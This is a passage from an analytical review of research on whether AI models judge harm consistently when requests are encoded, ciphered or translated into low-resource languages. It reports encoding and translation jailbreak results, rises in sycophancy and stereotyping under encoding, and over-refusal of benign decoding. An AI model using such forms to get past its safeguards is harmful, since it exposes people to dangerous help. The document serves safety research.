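The other premise is that putting a request in another form doesn't change the effects of the answer. This is true of most translations and reversible encodings, but it can be false when the change of form affects the answer as well as the request.

A model that explains how software could copy every photograph from a website, but declines to write that software, is not contradicting itself. The explanation is useful mainly to programmers, while the finished program is useful to anyone who can start it. This difference is shrinking because a coding model can turn a precise description into working software in minutes. If the explanation is detailed enough for that, providing it enables nearly the same thing as providing the program.

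Running the program is a further step, because the model then acts instead of supplying information. Mowshowitz reports that, under a new note in the October 2026 Spec, a model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. So if a model may not perform a task itself, it shouldn't write a program that performs the task and have another agent run it.

Putting a request into mathematics can change the answer in the opposite direction, by removing everything practical. At least two people in London have exactly the same number of hairs on their heads, because there are more Londoners than possible numbers of hairs. This argument proves that the two people exist but doesn't help anyone find them. If someone recasts a dangerous request as mathematics and the answer is a proof of this kind, the model can give it, even though it would refuse the practical version. Other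 proofs show that something exists by giving a procedure for finding it, and a reader who knows what the symbols stand for can follow the procedure. The model has to consider what a competent reader could do with the answer, because how abstract it looks is a poor guide.

A model may also read or write a form so badly that its answer is of little use. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a consistent loss of usefulness, which they call the jailbreak tax, in answers obtained by bypassing safeguards. Accuracy in mathematics fell by up to 92%. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, because it is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb are correct.

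This loss of value matters when estimating how much harm an unstable model does, because a harmful-response rate counts useless and useful answers equally. But it is a poor reason to relax the judgment. The 92% figure is the largest loss, so some bypassed answers kept more of their value, and the loss may shrink as models become more fluent in the form. Garbled instructions can also be harmful themselves, for example if they give the wrong dose.

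A model that can't read a request at all has nothing to judge, so it should say that it can't read the text. This agrees with a general rule in the 2025 Spec that a model unable to carry out an instruction should say so explicitly.

Cultural differences can change the effect of a request even when it is translated literally. An owl suggests wisdom in English, but calling someone an owl in Hindi means calling them a fool. A literal Hindi translation of "Write a poem comparing my teacher to an owl" therefore turns a compliment into an insult. Because the meaning has changed, a different judgment would not be a verdict flip. The same applies to more serious cases, such as a slogan that incites violence in one country but means nothing in another.

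In these cases, the judgment should depend on the audience. An English speaker who wants a slogan for a crowd in Delhi should get the same judgment as a Hindi speaker who wants it for the same crowd. The language of a request is only a rough clue to who the audience is, and the content of the request is often a better one.

### Requests to translate or decode a text

Sometimes a user supplies a text and the task itself is to translate, decode or reformat it. "How do I pick a lock?" and "Translate 'How do I pick a lock?' into German" share most of their words, but only the first asks for instructions. A judgment based on alarming words would fail to distinguish the two requests.

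In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text that the user provides, even if the result is something the model would not normally write. The rule covers translation, paraphrase, summary, classification, encoding, formatting and grammar correction. In one example, a user asks for a German translation of a question about whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model should simply translate the question.

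OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little from a transformed copy, especially since many other tools can produce one. Transforming text also has many legitimate uses, such as content moderation. Under this rule, many of the refusals that hinder researchers in translating safety tests would count as mistakes, because a translated question contains no instructions.

The rule's limits follow from its reasoning. The model may use only material from the user's own text, so it may not fill in missing parts, correct instructions meant for a harmful act, or look up forbidden content from a title or link. This sometimes calls for a worse translation than usual. A good translator would point out the missing zero in a cake recipe that gave an oven temperature of 18 degrees, but the model should leave such errors alone in dangerous instructions.

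OpenAI's other policies also still apply under the exception, which covers only information, so calling a forbidden action a translation doesn't make it permissible. Some material gets no exception. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises an earlier version of the spec that allowed transformations of restricted and sensitive content but prohibited them for sexual content involving minors.

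The weak point in OpenAI's reasoning is that having a text is different from being able to read it. Someone with a page of technical instructions in a language they don't know gains a lot from a translation. For German, the answer is that other tools could translate the page anyway. That answer is less convincing for a language that translation programs handle badly, or for a cipher that only a strong model can break. In those cases the model may give the user something they couldn't get elsewhere, so it should judge the decoded text by what it would newly enable. A translation can also reach new victims, because the person a threatening letter is meant to frighten may not be able to read it until someone translates it.

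Decoding a text is also different from obeying it. By default, the 2025 Spec gives quoted text no authority, so a command inside a passage that the user wants translated is only text to translate. If the user says "Decode this and do what it says", the decoded text becomes the request, and the model should judge it as if the user had typed it in plain English.

This rule may have changed in detail since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers and about how models handle false premises and describe their own limits. The October 2026 reorganisation was larger, but Mowshowitz, working from a comparison of the two texts, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The translation rule is therefore unlikely to have been reversed.

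Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cannabis example from 2025 has the same weakness. An example with an unreadable page of technical instructions would be more useful.

### A defensible norm

These objections narrow the norm without defeating it. A defensible version has two parts:

- A model should make the same harm judgment on two requests if it can read both, if the answers would enable the same people to do the same things, and if the user's words and conduct point to the same purpose.
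- Form alone should never make a model more lenient. It may make a model more cautious only if the user seems to have chosen the form to hide the request, and only if the request was already a close call.

The second part treats a homemade cipher differently from Welsh, and nearly always treats Base64 like plain text. It also lets a developer penalise a user's account for repeated evasion.

The same judgment can lead to different answers. OpenAI's example reply to someone asking about suicide gives an American helpline number and advises people elsewhere to look for support in their own country. Under the same judgment, a Welsh speaker in Cardiff should get a British number.

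The amount of help should match, however, and a count of refusals can miss a difference. In September 2025 OpenAI replaced the Spec's guidance on refusal style with guidance on what it calls safe completion. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people for the terrorist group ISIS. The model declines to write it but offers to describe the warning signs of radicalisation. If a teacher made the same request in Welsh and the model only refused, neither reply would be harmful, but the teacher would get less help than an English speaker.

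The hardest case in practice is a language that a model reads only moderately well. If the model refuses whenever it is unsure, speakers lose help they are entitled to, but if it answers instead, they lose protection. Until the model improves, the developer has to choose which mistake to risk. The threshold above suggests that the model should refuse doubtful requests when the possible harm is severe and answer them when it is slight. The developer should also tell speakers of that language that the model is less reliable for them, so that they can decide when to look for help elsewhere.

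## Reversible encodings

Reversible encodings are the cleanest way to test whether a harm judgment stays the same when a request changes form, because no translator could have softened the text and no cultural difference could make the new version more or less harmful. Nearly all the encodings in Li and colleagues' experiments are simple reversible substitutions.

The substitutions were chosen because models were unlikely to have seen them before. The test therefore differs slightly from one using Base64, which models learn to read during pretraining. Each model learned the encoding after its safety training ended, so any reluctance to help with encoded requests had to come mainly from what it had learned about harm in ordinary text.

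Li and colleagues tested four open models (Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and four commercial ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.3 Instant). They fine-tuned (further trained) the open models and GPT-4.1 mini on encoded text, and gave the other three encoded examples in the prompt instead. They then gave each model 100 held-out items from each of four tests, both in plain text and in the encoding. Three tests measured usefulness, with multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects (MMLU), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). The fourth was AdvBench, where an answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both gave it at least 3 out of 5 for explicit, actionable harm.

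### Why an unreadable request looks safe

Before fine-tuning, Llama3-8B scored zero on both harm and usefulness in the encoding, as did GPT-4.1 mini. A model that can't decode a request may guess, ask for clarification or produce nonsense, none of which helps anyone do harm. The judge models then record a safe answer, although the model never judged whether the request was harmful.

A model could score zero on the multiple-choice test, even though guessing among four options should get about 25%, because Li and colleagues first checked whether the model had recovered the question and marked the item wrong if it had not. They applied this check to both the fine-tuned models and their originals. Without it, lucky guesses would have looked like partial understanding, and the absence of harmful answers would have looked more like good judgment.

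This kind of safety disappears once the model learns to understand the encoding. As Llama3-8B was fine-tuned, its usefulness scores in the encoding rose from near zero towards its plain-text scores. Its harmful-response rate in the encoding also rose and settled at a high level, while its plain-text rate stayed low. A developer who tested the encoding only at the start of fine-tuning would have reported a perfect safety result.

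### Results once the models could read

The table shows results for the fine-tuned models, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the percentage in plain text, then in the encoding.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 57.3 → 72.3 | 63.3 → 64.3 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.7 → 28.0 | 78.7 → 65.0 | 54.7 → 55.3 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
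| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 → 40.0 | 75.0 → 68.3 | 75.0 → 4.7 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.3 → 29.0 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 52.7 → 54.0 | 80.3 → 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.7 → 53.0 | 89.0 → 90.0 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 13.3 → 74.3 |

GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its usefulness in the encoding, but its harmful-response rate rose by 61 percentage points. The averages don't show which verdicts changed, but for the rate to rise that much, the model must have changed its verdict on at least 61% of the requests.

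The models that learned from examples in the prompt showed a smaller effect. Gemini 3 Flash's harmful-response rate rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its usefulness scores changed by 7.3 points on MMLU and 2.0 points on GSM8K, and did not change on ARC-Challenge. Claude 4 Sonnet's harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 12.0%. It stayed strong on science and arithmetic but lost more on MMLU, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to withhold an answer or ask for clarification when the multiple-choice questions were encoded.

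Two of the open models don't fit the general pattern. Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to most plain requests, so it had little room to get worse. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on arithmetic fell sharply in the encoding, but a better-matched test suggests that it could still read encoded text. Li and colleagues rewrote each AdvBench request as a harmless one with the same structure and roughly the same length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. People then checked whether each answer fulfilled the harmless request. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 85.3% of these requests in plain text and 83.7% in the encoding.

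The twins also address a weakness in comparing exam questions with harmful requests, which is that the two differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness. For the four models tested on the twins (all the fine-tuned ones except Mistral-7B), success on them fell by 0.7 to 4.4 points, while harmful responses rose by 51 to 64 points.

The usefulness scores are strong only relative to the same fine-tuned model's plain-text scores. Fine-tuning itself lowered GPT-4.1 mini's plain-text score on MMLU from 79.3% to 62.7% and raised its plain-text harmful-response rate from zero to 13.3%. These figures therefore don't describe the models as the companies released them.

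### The effect of harmful examples

In the main experiments, 10% of the material that taught the encoding consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Some of the rise may therefore come from these examples rather than from the change of form.

Li and colleagues varied the share of harmful material in Llama3-8B's fine-tuning data to measure how much it contributed to the effect. With no harmful material, the harmful-response rate was 1.7% in plain text and 40.3% in the encoding. With 5%, the rates were 2.0% and 61.3%, and with 20% they were 5.3% and 79.7%. Harmful examples raised the rate mostly in the encoding, but well over half the effect seen with 10% harmful material appeared without any.

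The harmful examples mattered much more for Gemini 3 Flash. Its harmful-response rate rose from 1% to 11% when the prompt contained only harmless encoded examples, so most of the jump to 43.0% must have come from the harmful ones. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. Its rate rose from 0% to 28% after harmless examples but was only 12.0% when some were harmful, perhaps because the harmful examples made the exchange easier to recognise as misuse. The harmless-only figures are better estimates of the effect of the change of form by itself, and they show Claude 4 Sonnet as more affected than Gemini 3 Flash, rather than less.

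Llama3-8B's low plain-text rate is evidence against another explanation, that fine-tuning on any material weakens a model's refusals. A further experiment makes that explanation even less likely. Adding plain-text refusals to the fine-tuning data barely changed the harmful-response rate in the encoding, which was 38.3%. Adding the same refusals in encoded form cut it to 8.3%. (Whether such [training](#) extends to forms it doesn't include is a separate question.) The model could still refuse, but additional training on English refusals did not carry over to the encoding.

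The size of the gap also depends on whether the model writes out the decoded request before answering. In the main experiments, the fine-tuned models did this for the usefulness tests but answered harmful requests directly in the encoding. Li and colleagues repeated the harmless-only fine-tuning with the same procedure for both. When the models answered both kinds of request directly, the harmful-response rates in the encoding were 41.3% for Llama3-8B and 48.7% for Gemma-7B. When they wrote out both kinds first, the rates fell to 14.3% and 20.7%. Gemma-7B's rate in plain text was then 17.7%, which left a gap of 3 percentage points.

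Li and colleagues prefer the direct procedure because writing out a harmful request in English brings back the refusals learned in English, and they want to know whether a model refuses without that help. This is reasonable, but it means the 40.3% figure measures judgment only when a model answers directly. A model that routinely restates an encoded request before acting on it could do much better.

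### How harm falls as the text becomes unreadable

If comprehension makes the harmful answers possible, corrupting the text should reduce them. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the encoded text. Each cell below gives the GSM8K score and then the harmful-response rate, both measured in the encoding.

| Error rate | Deletion | Replacement | Insertion |
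|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0 / 64.3 | 60.3 / 64.0 | 60.3 / 65.7 |
| 20% | 18.7 / 18.0 | 18.3 / 29.7 | 10.0 / 60.7 |
| 40% | 1.3 / 0.7 | 2.7 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 36.0 |

As the rate of deletions and replacements rises, the model becomes both less useful and less harmful. At an error rate of 40%, it solves almost no arithmetic problems and gives almost no harmful answers. It looks as safe as it did before it learned the encoding because, as before, it can barely use the encoding.

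Insertion is the exception. At 40%, the model gets every arithmetic problem wrong but still gives harmful answers to 36.0% of requests. All the original characters remain in order, with others in between, so the model may still be able to get the gist of a sentence. The gist is often enough to answer an open-ended request, but solving an arithmetic problem usually requires every detail.

Human review of the answers at a 30% insertion rate supports this explanation. For harmful requests, 37% of the answers were coherent and specific to the request, and 7% were partly related to it. The judge models had labeled 45% as harmful, so that figure wasn't simply the result of gibberish being misclassified as harm. For the harmless twins, 28% of the answers were coherent and specific and 12% were partly related, although the model scored close to zero on all three exam-style tests.

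Exam scores can therefore underestimate how well a model can read an encoding. The insertion results show that a model may fail an arithmetic test in an encoding it can read, so a developer relying on that test might wrongly conclude that no safeguard is needed. Harmless twins of the harmful requests are a better check because they require the same kind of reading.

### Flattery and stereotypes

Post-training is meant to instil other habits besides refusal. Li and colleagues also measured sycophancy, or how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion instead of the benchmark's reference answer. The rate rose from 52.0% in plain text to 68.7% in the encoding for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 56.0% to 70.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini.

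The test for social bias uses questions that can't be answered from the text provided. One describes a janitor and a professor and asks which did better in high school. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, and the test counts how often a model picks the person the stereotype favours. That rate rose from 2.0% to 15.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 7.3% to 28.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

These results suggest that the problem extends beyond refusals. The evidence on bias is weaker than it looks, however, because it takes careful reading to notice that a text leaves a question open. A model that reads the encoding slightly less well might pick a person more often because it misses this. Ruling out that explanation requires knowing how often the model picked the person who doesn't fit the stereotype. If those answers rose as much as the stereotyped ones, the cause would be poor reading rather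 than prejudice.

### What happens inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for where the harm judgment goes wrong inside Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. Their fine-tuning had added a small adjustment to each layer, so they could switch the adjustments off in groups. Without those in the first eight layers, the share of encoded questions that the model decoded correctly fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, and its usefulness fell to zero in the encoding but was unaffected in plain text. Without those in the last eight layers, the model still decoded 74.3% of questions but answered 36.0% correctly, down from 57.0%. Decoding therefore depends heavily on the early layers, and the later ones help to turn a decoded question into an answer.

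They next trained a probe on plain requests and their harmless twins, then applied it unchanged to encoded requests. They scored it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. In layers 16 to 20, the probe scored about 99% on plain requests and about 80% on encoded ones. In layers 0 to 7, it scored only about 50% on encoded requests, which is chance level.

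So the middle layers do represent an encoded request as harmful, but less distinctly than a plain one. The 80% figure may understate how much information about harm these layers contain, since a probe trained on encoded requests might detect some that this one misses.

Li and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the difference affects the answer. While the model was answering an encoded harmful request, they replaced some of its early and middle activations with those from the same request in plain text. The harmful-response rate fell from 52% to 2% in the model fine-tuned on harmless material, and from 68% to 8% in the model fine-tuned with 10% harmful material.

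These reductions of 50 and 60 points show that the later layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input, but not that a faint harm signal is the only thing missing. The patched activations carry everything the model computed from the plain request at those places, including the fact that it was in English. As a control, patching in activations from a harmless plain request would show how much of the effect comes from the English text alone. The experiment also leaves open whether the model fails to recognise harm or fails to act on it, which is the question behind [research on refusal directions](#), the directions in a model's activations that govern whether it refuses.

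### How widely the result holds

In most of these models, the effect is far too large to be due to chance, even with 100 requests per test. When Li and colleagues extended the AdvBench set to 300 requests for three models, the gaps changed by less than three points. The extra requests were rewordings of the first 100, so they add less information than new ones would. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones on 96% of GPT-4.1 mini's first 100 encoded answers.

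The result also held with other encodings and in larger models. Two other substitutions gave Llama3-8B harmful-response rates of 73.3% and 66.7%. With a reversible encoding that was not a substitution, Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 1.0% to 23.3%, while none of its usefulness scores fell by more than seven points. The rate for Llama3-70B, a much larger model than Llama3-8B, rose from 2% in plain text to 63% in the encoding, while none of its usefulness scores changed by more than four points.

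The effect was much weaker in conversations. On a test where the harmful purpose emerges over three turns, Llama3-8B fine-tuned only on harmless material gave harmful responses in 12.7% of plain-text cases and 15.3% of encoded ones. That difference is small enough to be noise, but it grew to 11 points when 20% of the fine-tuning material was harmful.

The substitutions change individual characters, which disrupts the familiar tokens a model normally reads. Translations and program code consist of tokens the model saw many times in pretraining, so these rates are a poor guide to how it will handle them. The models also had to be taught to read the encodings. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model's abilities can carry over to a new form without the matching judgment, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would meet the problem.

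### Decoding as the task itself

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* avoids the need for fine-tuning by using well-known ciphers and asking models only to decode them. It tests five models from 2024 on harmless passages, harmful questions and the openings of harmful answers. The paper compares these texts to separate two kinds of safety, refusing a harmful instruction and declining to generate harmful text.

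Someone who asks a model to decode a harmful question gets back only the question, so the study counts a refusal to decode it as excessive caution. This is in line with OpenAI's rule on translating text that a user supplies. But decoding a harmful answer could give the user dangerous instructions.

With a simple shift cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless passages exactly, but only 64% of the harmful questions and 78% of the harmful answers. It thus withheld questions more often than answers, although answers should be the more dangerous to reproduce. GPT-4o decoded 90% of the harmless passages, 76% of the harmful questions and 95% of the harmful answers, so it showed no sign of withholding the answers. But the answers were short opening lines with little or no dangerous content, and a model might reasonably treat a full set of instructions differently.

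A drop in exact decoding is also an imperfect measure of refusal. With a second cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 90% of harmless passages and 58% of harmful questions. A score for overlapping words and phrases fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so many of the failures were decodings with small mistakes. With the shift cipher, the same score fell from 1.00 to 0.65, about as much as exact decoding did, as one would expect if the model had refused outright about a third of the time.

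The study also tested separate filters on GPT-4o. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, made almost no difference when it checked the encoded input, since it couldn't tell harmful ciphertext from harmless. When it checked the decoded output, the share of harmful questions that came through decoded exactly, averaged over four ciphers, fell from 42% to 5%, with no loss on harmless passages. Many of those blocks were mistakes by the study's own standard. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text did worse, cutting exact decoding of harmless shift-cipher passages from 90% to 10% while letting Morse code through.

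### Newer commercial models

GPT-5.3 Instant gave a harmful encoded answer to only 1% of Li and colleagues' encoded harmful requests. It refused 70% of them with a reply in plain English and another 26% with an encoded reply. Without its usefulness scores in the encoding, we can't tell whether the model recognised the harm or was declining any encoded exchange. Li and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

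Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty replies to the encoded prompts, each with a refusal code. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that this code appears when a separate classifier intervenes, so the empty replies are weak evidence of the model's own judgment. They are also surprising, because Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters aimed narrowly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests. If the filters also stopped harmless encoded prompts, the model and filters together would score zero on both harm and usefulness, as would a model that couldn't decode the prompts.

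Companies' published tests of more recent models don't show how well those models handle encoded harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test of single harmful requests in seven human languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds) and 99.53% of the time with the one used on claude.ai. These figures pool the seven languages, and the forms listed for the test don't include encodings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but each figure combines different kinds of test, so the comparison doesn't show whether refusals of encoded requests also improved.

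## Human languages

Harm judgments should be more stable under translation than under an invented encoding, because a translated request uses words that may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. However, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised a widely used model's harmful-response rate from under 1% to 79%. Another 2023 study it describes found that such languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to draw harmful content.

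The usual explanation is that models have seen too little text in these languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), all 53 African languages on Wikipedia together have less than 5% of its articles, while German alone has 4.6%.

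Scarce text does not fully explain why harmful answers are more common in some languages than in others. Harmful answers do not become steadily rarer as the amount of text in a language grows, and English is not the safest language for every model.

### Failures after a safe answer in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The mean share of requests that a model answered safely in English but unsafely in translation, out of all those it answered safely in English, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%, depending on the model.

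Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation services, published what appears to be an earlier account of the same tests. A commercial translation program produced the 78 versions of each request, and people checked samples. An automatic grader labelled more than 210,000 answers, which works out to about 270 requests per model in each language.

In most of the models, the failures were concentrated in certain language families. Welo Data reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, such as Luo and Yoruba, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If 20% of the Indo-European answers were unsafe, 29–32% of the answers in the other two families would be. Word order made no meaningful difference. Welo Data suggests that the pattern follows the amount of available text.

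Translation programs also learn from text, though, and they tend to be worst in the same languages. Some of their output is so garbled or repetitive that it no longer conveys the request. Migone acknowledges that this could explain the order of the language families. It can't easily explain the differences between models, because every model received the same translations. Those differences were statistically significant and remained after every control Migone applied. So the evidence is stronger that models differ in which families they handle badly than that any family is inherently worse.

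The ranking of the models is even less reliable. Migone compared three ways of conditioning on a safe English answer, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on which way was used, even though their answers stayed the same.

For example, suppose there are 100 requests, 60 of them blatant and 40 borderline. Model A answers all 100 safely in English but fails on 6 blatant and 20 borderline ones in translation, a failure rate of 26%. Model B fails on all 40 borderline requests in English, which removes them from its score. It then fails on 12 of the 60 blatant ones in translation, a rate of 20%, so it looks safer than A. But on the 60 requests that both models answered safely in English, A fails on 10% and B on 20%. A's overall rate is higher because its score still includes the borderline requests, which are harder to get right in translation.

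A high conditional rate can also come from a model that is unsafe in every language. One of Welo Data's four groups of models roughly fit this pattern, with unsafe rates that were high in every language and differed from English by less than six points. In the most affected group, the unsafe rate rose by 20 to 25 points.

### Models that do worst in English

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail's 315 requests, in ten languages. They ran most models at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations, and repeated every request ten times.

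Of the 22 configurations that did worst in English, 16 are versions of four Grok models from xAI, four are versions of one DeepSeek model, and two are versions of Claude. At the standard setting, 6 of the 16 models tested did worst in English, a similar proportion to that across all configurations. The DeepSeek result may not matter much in practice, since that model gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall.

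Across all 16 configurations, Grok's harmful-response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. English was still six to nine points higher than the other three after excluding answers that showed a failure to understand the language. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in the low-resource language.

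Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, a differently constructed set of requests, and again 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Among them, eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones, so the result depends on the requests as well as the model. They don't have an explanation for the reversal.

It also occurs in an open model. The table gives harmful-response rates, in percent, from a test with translated requests by Neuwinger and colleagues.

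| Language | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B | Apertus-70B | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chinese | 12.2 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Dutch | 1.2 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Bulgarian | 6.0 | 11.4 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Estonian | 0.8 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Amharic | 5.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Llama-70B was about ten times as likely to give a harmful answer in English as in Dutch, while Olmo-32B was twice as likely to do so in Dutch as in English. Qwen-27B and gpt-oss gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time in every language. The Amharic figures may be skewed because Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic requests, and the answers left to score were not a random sample.

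### Separating the model, the request and the language

A harmful answer in Swahili could mean that the model's safeguards are weak in general, that the request is hard to judge in any language, that Swahili is hard for the model, or that something went wrong with this particular request in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate both students' ability and question difficulty from the same set of answers.

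They gave each possibility a number:

- $\theta$ is the model's general robustness.
- $\beta$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- $\gamma$ is the extra difficulty of the language, which is the same for every request.
- $\tau$ is the gap left over for this request in this language.

In its simplest form, the probability of a safe answer depends on robustness minus total difficulty:

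$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\theta - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at zero and approaches 100% as robustness rises further above difficulty. For English, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are zero by definition.

Take a request with $\beta = 0$, a language difficulty of 0.5 for Swahili, and two models with robustness 2 and 4. (All these values are invented.)

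| Case | Total difficulty | Safe answers, $\theta = 2$ | Safe answers, $\theta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| Swahili, no gap for this request | 0.5 | 82% | 97% |
| Swahili, gap of 1.5 | 2 | 50% | 88% |

Between the first row and the last, the weaker model loses 38 percentage points and the stronger one 10. Both models faced the same added difficulty, but the stronger one was more robust to begin with. Its smaller drop in the raw rates therefore does not reflect better Swahili safety training.

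The full equation has two refinements:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big).$$

$\alpha$ measures how sharply a request separates robust models from weak ones. The other addition, $\delta$, adjusts a model's robustness for each language. Without $\delta$, Swahili would count as equally hard for GPT and Grok. The estimates of $\delta$ were mostly positive for the non-reasoning Grok configurations, which means these configurations were more robust outside English.

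The answers alone can't determine all these numbers, because adding 1 to the difficulty of Swahili and subtracting 1 from every Swahili gap would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor requests, whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages, and held their gaps close to zero. For the other requests, they used a statistical assumption that pulls each gap towards zero unless the answers strongly support a larger one.

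The choice of anchors is a weak point. In a simulation with realistic gaps on half the requests, 27% of the chosen anchors had a gap of their own. When all the gaps pointed in the same direction, the figure was 60%, which is worse than picking anchors at random. The individual gaps also depend on which language serves as the reference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other languages, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55. The broader findings were steadier, and English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. A large gap is a good reason to read the request, but not a precise measurement.

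On answers held back from the fitting, the method ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 94% of the time, or 89% without the request-specific gaps. Predictions based on each language's average safety did so 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. In these ten languages, the model and the request matter far more than the language does.

### Mistranslation and cultural mismatch

Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so about one in nine was flawed. Translation quality explained very little of the variation in gaps, but it mattered a lot for a few requests.

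Seven of the 15 largest gaps came from a single request about hot-wiring a car, but the Bengali version is about warming a car. The Bengali version of another request, about selling drugs to children, is about medicine instead. The grading scale gave full marks only for a refusal and had no category for a helpful answer to a harmless question, so some of the supposed failures are probably correct judgments of a different request. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) found the same problem in Latvian, where 2 of 19 "harmful" requests that models had accepted were harmless in translation.

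A large gap between languages doesn't always mean a high failure rate. The Chinese version of a question about drugging someone's drink asks how to steal a sip of it, and 91% of the answers to that version still counted as safe. The gap was large because the models did even better in English.

Native speakers also reviewed 30 requests that had perfect translations but extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to American institutions such as the FBI, or to Social Security numbers, which have no direct equivalent in some countries. In five cases, the speaker judged that the request had become less threatening, less specific or different in tone, although every word was right. With only 30 requests, this evidence is suggestive at best, and nobody checked requests with small gaps for similar mismatches.

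Grading also adds errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the harmful-response rate for 150 requests in low-resource languages was 96.0%, 62.7% or 2.7%, depending on the automatic grader. Of 50 answers the study examined from Vicuna, an early open model, 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, so a grader that looks for refusal phrases will count them as successful jailbreaks.

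Translating the answers before grading them can also shift the result. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* compared labels for 163 Igbo answers before and after translation. The labels changed for 45 answers, and the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%. This 10.5-point rise is larger than the differences many studies report between languages.

### How far the two studies conflict

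Migone's conditional rates and Zhang and colleagues' finding that English can be less safe than another language can both be accurate for the same model. The eight non-reasoning Grok configurations gave harmful answers to 35.4% of English requests and 18.8% of Bengali ones. A conditional rate would exclude the 35.4% and measure how many of the remaining 64.6% received a harmful answer in Bengali. That rate could be anywhere from zero to 29%, and it would be 18.8% if the results in the two languages were unrelated. Translation would then look like a serious weakness, even though the model gives harmful answers about half as often in Bengali as in English.

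The conditional rate would still matter to a developer who had tested only in English, but a Bengali speaker can see from the plain rates how the model treats them compared with an English speaker.

Only three of MultiJail's ten languages are low-resource: Bengali, Javanese and Swahili. Welo Data found comparatively small gaps in the Indo-European family, which includes Bengali, and the Austronesian family, which includes Javanese. Only Swahili comes from a family where Welo Data found the largest gaps. We can therefore learn little about most of Migone's 78 languages from Zhang and colleagues' results.

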